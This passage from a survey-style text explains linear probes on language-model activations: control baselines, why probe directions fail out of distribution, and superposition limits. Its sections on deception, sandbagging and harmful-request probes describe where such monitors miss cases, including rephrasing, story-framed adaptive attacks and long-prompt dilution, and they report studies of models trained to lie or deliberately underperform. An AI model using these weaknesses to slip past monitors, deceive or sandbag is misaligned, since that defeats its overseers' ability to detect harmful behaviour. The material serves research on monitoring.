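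Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, used random labels as a control in a study of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They replaced each image with a black one and trained a linear probe at every layer to distinguish the two versions from the activation at the last text token. At the best layer, the probe's accuracy was at least 99% in all nine models. For three of the models, they then took 1,000 activations from the runs with real images, randomly assigned half to each class, and trained the same kind of probe. The average accuracy over layers was between 47.8% and 48.6%, and no layer of any model exceeded 53%.

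The control rules out the objection that a probe can tell any two groups of activations apart. It does not show that a probe can fit its training data perfectly and then fail on new data, because Hong and Quan first reduced the activations to 128 dimensions, where a probe could almost never fit 800 random labels exactly.

One of their models also shows how a held-out test can go wrong. In the first layer of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the probe's accuracy was 19%, far below the 50% expected by chance, and it reached 100% by layer 4. This model passes image information to the text through separate attention layers, so before the first of these, the activations for the real and the black image should be identical. Each question then appears twice with the same activation and opposite labels. If one copy is in the training data and the other in the test data, the probe tends to predict the training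 copy's label, which is wrong for the test copy.

In most datasets, related examples share a label, and the same leak inflates accuracy instead. Keeping related examples on the same side of the split prevents this. When Gao and colleagues grouped the Cities statements by entity, the mean best-layer accuracy over six models was still 99.4%, so overlap between training and test statements doesn't explain that score.

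### Random directions

Another common control replaces the probe vector with a random direction. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. They averaged the activation differences over 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair framed the same task as a conversation with either a real user or an AI evaluator. They tested the direction on 100 real user prompts and 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark. In each of six models, its AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer. Random directions stayed close to 0.5 at every layer, with little variation over ten draws.

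Random directions would average an AUROC of 0.5 on any data, because a direction and its opposite are equally likely and their AUROCs add up to 1. The small variation around that average shows that the two groups of prompts are not extremely far apart compared with the spread inside each group. If they were, most random directions would separate them one way or the other. The control does not show that the probe detects evaluation awareness specifically, since the benchmark prompts also differ from user chats in topic and style, and a direction for either of these would beat a random one.

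A random baseline can be harder to beat when researchers pick the best result from many layers. Heidari and colleagues also tested whether the probe's score on a prompt predicts how strongly the model's output mentions being tested. In Qwen3-32B, the probe's strongest rank correlation at any layer was 0.188 in absolute value across 3,000 outputs, which would normally count as highly significant for a single correlation. The largest among the random directions was 0.134, and in four of the six models the random directions did better than the probe.

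### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe trained on random labels for individual examples learns nothing that applies to new data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang built a stricter control from arbitrary labels that do carry over. They studied probes that read grammatical categories, such as noun or verb, from a model's activations. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random category, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. "Dog" might be in category 7 in both the training and test sentences. A probe can then score well on new sentences, but only by recognizing individual words and memorizing their categories.

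Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe identifies grammatical categories with 97% accuracy and the control task's random categories with 92%, its selectivity is 5 points, and memorized words could account for most of its success. If its control accuracy were 70%, its selectivity would be 27 points. On the language model ELMo, small neural networks used as probes were about as accurate as linear probes on the real task but much better at memorizing, so the linear probes were more selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second layer but considerably less selective, so comparing the layers by selectivity instead of accuracy reversed their ranking.

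A developer could test a safety probe in a similar way by giving each topic in the data a random label, training a second probe of the same kind on those labels, and testing it on new prompts about the same topics. If the second probe learns the random labels almost as well as the safety probe learns "harmful" and "harmless", the safety probe may have memorized which topics were harmful in its training data. Such a probe can have high held-out accuracy and still fail on new topics.

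### Probes on untrained networks

Even a selective probe can be accurate because of information in the input text rather than anything the model has learned. Researchers check this by fitting the same probe to a network with the same architecture and random weights. In 2018, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman tried this with recurrent networks, an older kind of language model. Probes on the untrained networks did strikingly well at grammatical tagging, but not when the probes had less training data.

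Much of this follows because random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. An untrained language model gives each token a random vector, and random attention weights then mix the vectors of earlier tokens into later activations in roughly equal parts. If the text is short enough, a given word's vector stands out from the interference, so a linear probe can often detect the word. A probe that adds up the vectors of "explosive", "detonator" and similar words acts as a keyword filter. Random nonlinear layers can also let a linear probe detect some combinations of words. Gorban and Tyukin suggest that concentration of measure explains the reported success of networks whose hidden weights stay random.

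Suppose a probe for weapon requests reaches 97% accuracy on a trained model and 94% on an untrained copy. Only three percentage points then require anything the model learned, and a word-counting classifier might have done nearly as well. The 97% still holds as an average-case guarantee for traffic like the test data, whether the probe relies on words or concepts. But it is poor evidence that the model has a concept of weapon requests, and if the probe relies on keywords, users can easily evade the filter by rephrasing.

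## Why a probe's direction can fail on new data

Two probes can give every training example the same score and still disagree about a new prompt, even if one detects words like "explosive" and the other detects requests for weapons. Fitting uses only the dot products between the probe vector and the training activations, and many different vectors produce the same dot products.

### Directions the training data leave free

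Suppose the activations x = (2, 1, 2) and y = (1, 2, 2) from the earlier three-dimensional example are the only training data, with x harmful and y harmless. The probe vector w = (1, −1, 0) gives them scores of 1 and −1. The vector u = (−2, −2, 3) is perpendicular to both activations, so w + u = (−1, −3, 3) gives the same two scores. But on the new activation (2, 1, 1), w gives 1 and w + u gives −2. With a threshold of 0, only the first probe flags it as harmful.

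Whenever n is smaller than d, many probe vectors give the same scores on the training data. The n training activations span at most n dimensions, which leaves at least d − n dimensions perpendicular to all of them. Adding a vector u from those dimensions to the probe vector w leaves the score of every training activation xᵢ unchanged, since (w + u)·xᵢ = w·xᵢ, but changes the score of a new activation x by u·x. Because u can be scaled by any real number, some choice of u gives any activation outside the span any score. Unlike in Cover's theorem, the labels here are fixed and correct.

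When there are more training examples than dimensions, it is usually impossible to change the probe vector without changing the training scores, but changes along directions in which the training data hardly vary still have little effect. Suppose the training activations have a standard deviation of 0.01 along some unit vector e. Adding 10e to the probe vector then shifts the training scores by a constant, which can be offset by adjusting the threshold, and adds variation with a standard deviation of only 0.1. If a new kind of text has a standard deviation of 1 along e, the same change adds variation with a standard deviation of 10 to its scores. Such directions are common. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective dimension below 100 for true and false statements in Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations have 8,192 dimensions.

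A formula shows how much a probe loses. Let δ be the difference between the two class means in the new data, and let Σ be the average covariance within the classes. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, the probe's AUROC is

Φ(s/√2), where s = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and wᵀΣw is the variance of the scores within a class. Suppose the classes' mean scores differ by 2 and the scores within each class have a standard deviation of 1. Then s = 2 and the AUROC is 0.92. Now suppose the new data keep this gap but also vary along a direction that barely varied in the training data, which adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 3 to the scores. Then s falls to 0.63 and the AUROC to 0.67. Both δ and Σ come from the new data, so measurements on the training distribution alone cannot determine the AUROC.

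*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) uses this formula to explain a regularity in the truthfulness experiments, in which researchers trained one probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. The ordinary cosine between two probe vectors explained 56% of the variation in AUROC, while a cosine that weights each direction by its variance in the test data explained 98%. Two probes can have a low ordinary cosine and still rank inputs almost identically, because most of the difference between them lies in directions where the data hardly vary. Computing the weighted cosine requires a probe fitted to labelled examples of the new data, so it can explain a failed transfer, but a developer without such examples cannot use it to predict one.

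### What regularisation chooses

Among probe vectors w that give the same training scores, the usual penalty on the squared length of w selects the shortest. Any w is the sum of a part a within the span of the training activations and a part u perpendicular to it. The training scores depend only on a, while the squared length is |a|² + |u|², so the penalty is smallest when u = 0. Plain gradient descent also gives u = 0 if it starts from zero, because every step adds a linear combination of training activations.

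Setting u to zero is a reasonable default because it keeps unseen directions from adding noise to the score. But if harmful and harmless inputs of a new kind differ only in those directions, the probe cannot separate them.

Within the span of the training activations, a penalty on the probe vector's length favours features with large activations, whether or not the developer cares about them. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is +1 for harmful content and −1 for harmless content, and the second is +3 for a blunt command and −3 for other phrasing. In the training data, all harmful prompts are blunt commands, (1, 3), and all harmless prompts are phrased in other ways, (−1, −3). The shortest probe vector that scores every harmful example at least 1 and every harmless example at most −1 is (0.1, 0.3). It gives a politely phrased harmful request, (1, −3), a score of −0.8, so the probe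 classifies the request as harmless.

In two dimensions, adding one polite harmful request to the training data fixes the probe, because the shortest vector becomes (1, 0), but in high dimensions one example may not be enough. Suppose that example also has a third coordinate of 10, which is zero for all other prompts. The shortest vector is then about (0.13, 0.29, 0.17). The probe fits the example by using its third coordinate, and still gives the next polite harmful request a score of −0.74. Since random activations are nearly perpendicular to one another in high dimensions, most training examples would have such a component of their own.

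Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found the same effect with images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the digit features alone separated the training images perfectly. They added one coordinate that agreed with the label on some share of the training images and always disagreed with it at test time. As that share rose from 50% to 100%, the test accuracy of the widest-margin classifier fell steadily. The classifier relied on the extra coordinate because using it for the majority of images, and the digit features for the few exceptions, takes a shorter weight vector than separating every image by its digit features.

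A probe's direction depends on the rule used to fit it. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared logistic regression with the difference between class means on seven safety benchmarks, holding out one at a time. It measured separation as the gap between safe and unsafe scores divided by the spread within each class. On the training benchmarks, separation was about 2.8 for logistic regression and about 1.1 for class means. On the three hardest held-out benchmarks, logistic regression lost this lead, with a separation of 0.85 compared with 0.95 for class means. But when Ying and colleagues tried both rules on truthfulness data, logistic regression did better across domains, so they chose it.

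### A deception probe on three new datasets

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied a probe with far fewer training examples than dimensions. The training data came from simple role-play scenarios that gave Llama-3.1-8B an opportunity to lie. After they removed 140 ambiguous responses, 59 honest and 172 deceptive ones remained. With d = 4,096, these 231 examples leave at least 3,865 dimensions unconstrained.

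The probe was a logistic regression fitted to layer 15 activations averaged over each response, and it was tested on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm, where the model has concealed its use of inside information and a user asks it to confirm that it used none. The AUROC was 0.706 on Insider Trading Report, where the model decides whether to disclose the inside information in a report, and 0.606 on Sandbagging, where the prompt tells the model to underperform deliberately on some tasks.

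The activations did contain the missing information. Yoo and Skapars kept the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which those activations vary most. Probes fitted to each target dataset within this 100-dimensional subspace reached 0.87 on Sandbagging and at least 0.93 on the other two.

Next they searched for a smaller set of components. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the AUROC on the target dataset, but still fit the probe's weights only to the role-play data. The search stopped at 8 to 15 components on average. The resulting probes reached an AUROC of 0.929 on Insider Trading Report and 0.832 on Sandbagging, closing more than 90% and 86% of the gap to the probes trained on those datasets.

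However, the search used labels from the target dataset. Yoo and Skapars scored each probe on target examples that the search had not used, but a developer facing an unknown kind of deception has no target labels, and a developer who has them could train on them directly. Yoo and Skapars therefore call the result an upper bound. The search also chose different components for each target, and no component appears in all three final lists. The experiment shows that a good subspace exists for each target, but it doesn't show that a single subspace works for deception in general.

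Yoo and Skapars also tried a method without target labels. For each component, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. GPT-5-mini described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. A probe built from the 19 components that scored 6, the highest rating given, in both of two runs had an AUROC of 0.881 on Insider Trading Report, recovering 78% of the improvement from the label-guided search. On Sandbagging, its AUROC was only 0.662, recovering 25%. One of the 19 components separates denial or deflection from giving details, a distinction that plausibly applies beyond role-play. GPT-5-mini gave another component a 3 because it mostly distinguished talk of medical leave from talk of projects, yet the label-guided search had picked that component for two targets.

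Free dimensions cannot fully explain the poor transfer. Yoo and Skapars tested probes that kept only the 7 to 14 components with the largest weights in the role-play probe. The 231 examples were ample to determine so few weights, yet these probes transferred about as badly as the original. The role-play data themselves led the probes to rely on cues that did not carry over. These results come from one model and one training dataset, and it is unknown how far they extend to others.

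### Two properties with the same labels

In the extreme case, two properties coincide on every training example, and no fitting method can distinguish them, however many examples there are. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always equal. If the training data contain only allies, a probe for the truth and a probe for the prescribed answer have the same labels, so fitting them produces the same probe.

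With a rival, the truth and the prescribed answer are always opposite, so the same probe's AUROCs for detecting each add up to exactly 1. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe fitted on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth with rivals over three training runs, which means it ranked the cases almost perfectly in reverse.

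Including rivals in the training data fixed the probe. When trained on both kinds of conversation, it had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same held-out activations, so the true bit was linearly accessible in them. Mixed training added labelled lies but also used about 700 examples instead of 350, and Jayabahu did not separate these effects by comparing equal numbers of examples. The prompt also states the bit explicitly, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. When a mixed-trained probe from this game was applied unchanged to a version in which the model had to infer the bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282.

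Aliasing does not always cause a reversal. In two other models, which always gave rivals the same answer, the probes fitted on allies had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. Jayabahu also compared two probes for Llama-3.1-8B under one version of the instructions, the first fitted under that version and the second under a reference version. Both were 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies, but with rivals the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986.

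Mixed training requires labelled examples of the behaviour the monitor should detect. A developer who wants to monitor a model for deception has no such examples from that model if nobody has yet caught it deceiving anyone.

### Wording patterns in malicious-input probes

Collections of harmful and harmless prompts can come close to perfect aliasing by accident. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate ordinary instructions and questions from published sets of malicious prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources, but they detected between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar malicious sets.

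Because each unfamiliar set contained only one class, a badly placed threshold could produce numbers like these even if the ranking were good. At least one probe had a worse problem than a badly placed threshold. This probe, on Llama-3.1-70B, flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts in Dolly but only 0.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench.

Wang and colleagues then tested what the probes had learned. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, was more than 95% accurate on most of the original dataset pairs. The researchers also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B and the AdvBench prompts, the probe classified only 21% of them as harmless, but 96% after GPT-4o paraphrased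 them. Alarming vocabulary also triggered the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

Adding more examples from the same kind of collection does not remove the problem. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, about 25 for every dimension of Llama-3.1-8B's activations. A linear probe's AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Most of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so any feature that identified the dataset also revealed the label. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a raw activation came from with 89% accuracy. Reweighting the samples, balancing the classes, and projecting out the directions that identify datasets did not close the gap.

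Geometry explains why a probe can rely on so many different cues, and why cues that never varied during training can have large effects later. But with 25 examples per dimension, the data no longer leave the probe's direction exactly undetermined, and the remaining problem is mainly that they contain too few informative contrasts. It would help to add harmful prompts written in the style of harmless ones, and harmless prompts written in the style of harmful ones. Another 100,000 prompts with the old correlations would mostly make the estimate of the wrong direction more precise.

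Even a broad training collection leaves out some variation. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) trained a probe on clean text from 29 datasets, then introduced about three ordinary typing errors per prompt. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe's recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. A typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43° to 56° on average, but the effect fell below 15% of that within about ten tokens. Training on prompts with typos reduced the loss of recall from 12 points to 3.7. Where a probe reads the activation can matter more than how its direction is fitted, since appending a short fixed text to the prompt and reading the activation there reduced the loss to 0.6 points.

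### Gemini's production probes

Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows how several kinds of data shift affect probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of these probes were trained on short prompts, but the tests included harmful requests inside very long prompts, which the researchers made by adding whole code repositories.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Adaptive attacks missed |
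|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Maximum over windows of ten tokens (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |

Averaging is enough to explain the first probe's failure on long prompts. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a request of 100 tokens accounts for one nine-thousandth of the mean score, so it would barely change the mean even if the probe's direction were perfect. The attention probe weights tokens by learned relevance, but 900,000 small weights can still add up to more than a few large ones. The selected probe averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so the rest of a long prompt doesn't dilute a short attack. Taking a maximum also makes false alarms more likely, because a single high score can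 flag a prompt. One variant that took the maximum over single tokens missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

Training on long prompts worked about as well as changing the architecture, but it took 22 times the resources. Training each type of probe from 100 random starting points and keeping the one that did best on validation data lowered the weighted test error by a median of only 0.003, while the best architecture improved on the linear probe by 0.039. Sending the 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either one alone, though the error bars were wide.

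None of these measures dealt with every shift. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of adaptive attacks, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten each harmful request as part of a story.

### When probes do transfer

Some probes work well far from their training data. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained deception probes on simple factual statements, each paired with an instruction to be honest or dishonest. They tested the probes on strategic deception, in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on evaluations. Jayabahu reports near-perfect AUROCs, between 0.96 and 0.999. Such scores would be very unlikely if the probes' directions reflected only the wording of the training set.

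The design of the training data helps to explain this. Both members of a pair contain the same statement, so its topic and wording cannot separate the classes. The method also leaves out the last five tokens of each statement, so the text often ends before it is clear whether the statement is true. The instruction does vary within a pair, so a probe can learn to detect the instruction instead of lying. When Jayabahu ran probes on responses that contained no claim and therefore could not be lies, the probes still separated the honest instruction from the deceptive one.

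A probe's success also depends on the target dataset. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, applied the same method to Gemma-2-9B and ten deception datasets. The mean AUROC was 0.689, with scores of 0.984 on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie and 0.374 on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. Probes trained on the target datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the relevant information was linearly accessible in those nine.

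Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, and the set of facts 2.5%. An instruction about dishonesty under pressure raised the MASK result from 0.374 to 0.697. The best single probe chosen in advance reached a mean of 0.721. Picking the best instruction for each dataset afterwards gave 0.797, but this larger gain required knowing the target, as it did in Yoo and Skapars's component search.

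Truthfulness probes show a similar pattern. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as definitions, logic or facts about fictional worlds, transferred well to the other four. But the same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each, so a general direction existed even though training on a single domain did not produce it.

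That joint probe had seen examples from every domain, so its success does not show transfer to a new one. In a stricter test, *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes for correct answers on one dataset and tested them on three others, where their average AUROCs were 0.39 to 0.66. When the probes were trained on several datasets and tested on one left out of training, the averages for five instruction-tuned models rose to between 0.73 and 0.91. The three GPT-2 models hardly improved, with averages of at most 0.56, but it is unclear whether this was due to their small size or lack of instruction tuning.

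## Superposition and how many features a linear probe can read

A developer with unlimited labelled data could avoid most of these failures, because the data would determine the best probe vector. But even the best vector can misread an activation if the model stores more features than it has dimensions. The features' representation vectors then overlap, so a probe for one feature also responds to others. How much this matters depends on how many features are active at once and whether the probe has to be right for every combination of them.

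### Two features in one dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates superposition with a model that stores two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently present with probability p, and its value is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The activation is h = z₁ − z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the values of the two features.

A linear decoder estimates z₁ as a multiple of h plus a constant. Half of the variance of h comes from z₂, so the best linear estimate explains exactly half of the variance of z₁, however rare the features are. A ReLU decoder, which replaces negative numbers with 0, estimates z₁ as max(h, 0) and z₂ as max(−h, 0). It is wrong only when both features are present, because they cancel and h = 0. It explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or about 99% for p = 0.01.

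The linear decoder detects the first feature as well as the ReLU decoder does. A probe that flags the feature when h exceeds 0.5 does so in exactly the cases where the ReLU decoder reports it, and its AUROC is 0.995 for p = 0.01. The linear estimate of z₁ is about half a unit too low both when only the first feature is present and when only the second is, but it is still higher in the first case.

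Shi and colleagues also give a general limit. If m features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, any linear decoder that reads them from d dimensions leaves, on average, at least 1 − d/m of their variance unexplained. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that is 99.6%. As in the small example, this limit applies to estimating features' values, and a probe may still detect whether a feature is present.

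Some combinations of features produce the same activation, so no decoder can tell them apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three colours are stored in a plane, with red, green and blue pointing 120° apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so white and black produce the same activation. If at most two of the colours are present, each activation corresponds to only one mixture. The theory of superposition therefore assumes sparsity, meaning that at most k features are active on one input, with k much smaller than m.

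### Interference

In the general case, the activation is

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m,

where a_j is the representation vector of feature j and z_j is its value on the input. A linear probe for feature i takes the dot product of x with its probe vector w_i, which gives

w_i·x = z_i(w_i·a_i) + Σ z_j(w_i·a_j), with the sum over all j other than i.

If we scale w_i so that w_i·a_i = 1, the first term is the value the probe should output. The second term is interference, to which inactive features contribute nothing because their z_j is zero. Positive interference can cause a false alarm when feature i is absent, and negative interference can hide the feature when it is present.

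In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two properties that researchers have often treated as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of this kind. Linear accessibility means that some probe vector recovers the feature's value to within an error ε on every input in a stated set. The model with h = z₁ − z₂ has linear representation but not linear accessibility for any ε below 0.5. To recover z₁, a probe would have to multiply h by a constant that gives a value close to 1 when h = 1 and close to 0 when h = −1, but any constant gives opposite values at those two points.

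### Reading every combination of k features

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions, d, a model needs for linear probes to recover all m features, to within ε, on every input with at most k active features, where feature values can be anything between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, they prove that d on the order of k² log m is enough, and that d must be at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k). The number of readable features can therefore grow exponentially with d if k is fixed, but the required d grows roughly quadratically with k.

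The proof that k² log m is enough uses nearly perpendicular random directions. Each feature gets a random unit vector, which serves as both its representation vector and its probe vector. If every pair of these vectors has a cosine below ε/k, then k active features shift any reading by less than k × ε/k = ε. By the earlier union-bound calculation for random directions, all the cosines are below μ with probability at least 1 − δ if

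d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)).

Setting μ = ε/k gives a dimension proportional to k² log m.

The lower bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every choice of vectors, including probe vectors that differ from the representation vectors. The dot products w_i·a_j form an m × m matrix. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d because all the vectors have d coordinates. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a low-rank matrix with ones on the diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal.

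Garg and colleagues apply this result to every group of m/(4k + 1) features. If d is too small, each group contains a pair in which one feature shifts the other's reading by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, which limits how many connections a network can have without containing a fully connected group of a given size, then implies that such pairs are so common that at least one probe receives shifts of this size from 2k different features. At least k of those shifts have the same sign, so an input that activates only those k features moves the reading by more than ε, which violates the requirement.

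Nonlinear decoding needs far fewer dimensions. In compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, a decoder picks the feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that could have produced the activation. With suitable representation vectors, such as random ones, this exactly recovers every input with k active features using on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. The decoder must know all m representation vectors, and nobody knows all of them for a trained language model.

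*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, for a million features (m) with 100 active (k), nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery needs about 20,000. It notes that a typical model width of 4,096 lies between the two. The calculation sets the unknown constants in the bounds to 1, so it illustrates how the requirements scale but does not show that linear probes fail at a width of 4,096. In the paper's simulations, nonlinear recovery became accurate at about twice k ln(m/k) dimensions.

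### Why a bias and a ReLU do not help

A neural network layer adds a bias to each dot product and applies a function such as ReLU, but this gives it no advantage over a linear probe in detecting whether a feature is present. Suppose ReLU(w·x + b) is positive exactly when the feature is present. Since ReLU never decreases as its input grows, every activation with the feature must have a higher w·x than every activation without it, so a linear probe with a suitable threshold also separates the two groups. Garg and colleagues prove that their lower bound also holds for this detection task, in which features are either on or off, so it holds for ReLU and any other function that never decreases.

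### Representation vectors and probe vectors

The interference formula contains only dot products between a probe vector and a representation vector, so two features can have strongly overlapping representation vectors and still not interfere. Suppose a two-dimensional model represents "cat" by (1, 0) and "happy" by (1, 1), which are 45° apart. The probe vector (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly, since its dot product with (1, 0) is 1 and with (1, 1) is 0. The probe vector (0, 1) reads "happy" perfectly, since its dot product with (1, 0) is 0 and with (1, 1) is 1. Each probe vector is 45° from its own feature's representation vector, and the two probe vectors are 135° apart.

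The discrepancy can be much larger. Take unit vectors that work well as both representation and probe vectors, and add two new dimensions to the space. Give every representation vector a component of 3 along the first new axis, and every probe vector a component of 3 along the second. The dot products between probe and representation vectors stay the same, so the probe readings do too. But any two representation vectors now have a cosine of about 0.9, while a feature's representation and probe vectors have a cosine of only 0.1. Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this and show that such arrangements require long vectors. If all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each probe vector must nearly coincide with its representation vector, and the vectors for different features must be nearly perpendicular.

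The cosine between two probe vectors, or between two representation vectors, is therefore poor evidence of interference. To learn whether "refusal" interferes with a deception probe, a researcher needs to compare the probe vector for deception with the representation vector for refusal. The distinction also matters for intervention, because adding a feature to an activation requires that feature's representation vector, and using its probe vector instead may add other features too.

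### Reading one given combination

The uniform bound requires many dimensions because it assumes that all k active features shift a reading in the same direction. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers an easier case in which the set of active features is fixed in advance, the representation vectors are independent, uniformly random directions, and each vector also serves as its feature's probe vector. Vompa proves that on the order of k log m dimensions are then enough to read all m features to within ε, with high probability.

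The saving comes from cancellation. With typical cosines of 1/√d, 50 active features would cause interference of about 50/√d if all the signs agreed, but with random signs it is typically √50/√d, which is seven times smaller. Vompa shows that interference from k features of strength at most 1 exceeds ε with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/(2k)). A union bound over the m features gives the sufficient dimension

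d = (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure and the activation contains nothing besides the features.

Suppose a model stores a million features, of which 50 are active with strength 1. A threshold of 0.5 detects each feature correctly if the error stays below 0.5. With a failure probability of 0.01, Vompa's formula gives 400 × ln(200,000,000), or about 7,600 dimensions. For the uniform guarantee, every cosine must be below 0.5/50 = 0.01, and the formula from Garg and colleagues' proof gives 20,000 × 32.2, or about 645,000 dimensions.

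| What the probes must read correctly | Sufficient dimensions for k = 50 | Largest k at d = 4,096 | Largest k at d = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All million features, every input with k active features | 645,000 | 3 | 5 |
| All million features, a million given inputs | 13,200 | 15 | 31 |
| All million features, one given input | 7,600 | 26 | 53 |
| One feature, one given input | 2,120 | 96 | 193 |

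These sizes are all sufficient, but a smaller model might meet the same guarantee, and a better proof can lower the figure. For example, there are about 10²³⁵ ways to choose 50 active features from a million. Applying Vompa's bound to each choice, with every combination of signs, and adding up the failure probabilities gives a uniform guarantee at about 240,000 dimensions instead of 645,000. This calculation also shows where the second factor of k comes from, since the logarithm of the number of combinations is roughly proportional to k. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues contains an unspecified constant, so it gives no minimum size for this example.

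The second row of the table shows that the required dimension less than doubles when the number of inputs covered rises from one to a million, provided the inputs do not depend on the representation vectors. An attacker who searches for features that interfere with a probe violates this condition, because the attacker chooses inputs based on the vectors.

Vompa's guarantee holds with high probability over random vectors, for a fixed set of active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for an average-case guarantee, where the vectors are fixed and the input is random. Their decoder adds a bias and a ReLU to the dot products. If the vectors overlap little and are evenly spread, and each feature is active independently with the same probability, the decoder identifies the active features with high probability for k up to the order of d/log m. They could guarantee this for every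 possible input only up to the order of √d, even with the most evenly spread vectors.

The 7,600-dimension example also shows why variance explained is a poor test for a monitor. The interference has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so an error of 0.5 is more than six standard deviations. Yet if all million features are equally common and independent, the best linear decoder explains on average only d/m, or 0.8%, of a feature's variance. Each feature is present on only one input in 20,000, and the small interference on the other 19,999 inputs adds up to far more variance than the feature itself has.

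Vompa checked the theory by running 40,000 simulated trials for each of many settings, with up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions. As failures became rare, their measured frequency approached an estimate that treats the interference as Gaussian, and this estimate never exceeds the proven bound. The simulations used random vectors, as the theorem assumes. Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative, since training isn't guaranteed to produce uniformly random directions.

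### How many features are active, and how strongly

Nobody knows m or k for a trained language model, so we can't tell from the table whether a probe on Llama-3.1-8B should work. The number of features also depends on what we count as a feature. An activation in the middle of a news article might encode the language, topic, current word, grammatical structure, people mentioned and much else, so k = 50 may be too low or too high.

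Interference depends on how strong the active features are as well as how many there are. In Vompa's proof, its size depends on the sum of the features' squared values, so 5,000 features of strength 0.1 interfere as much as 50 of strength 1. In the worst case, all the contributions have the same sign and the interference depends on the plain sum of the values, so the 5,000 weak features can interfere ten times as much as the 50 strong ones.

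Weak features are also harder to detect. If the target has strength 0.1 while 50 others have strength 1, the error must stay below 0.05 to distinguish presence from absence. Because the sufficient dimension is proportional to 1/ε², it rises a hundredfold, from 7,600 to about 765,000. This could matter for a feature such as deceptive intent, which might be weak in a text full of strongly represented topics.

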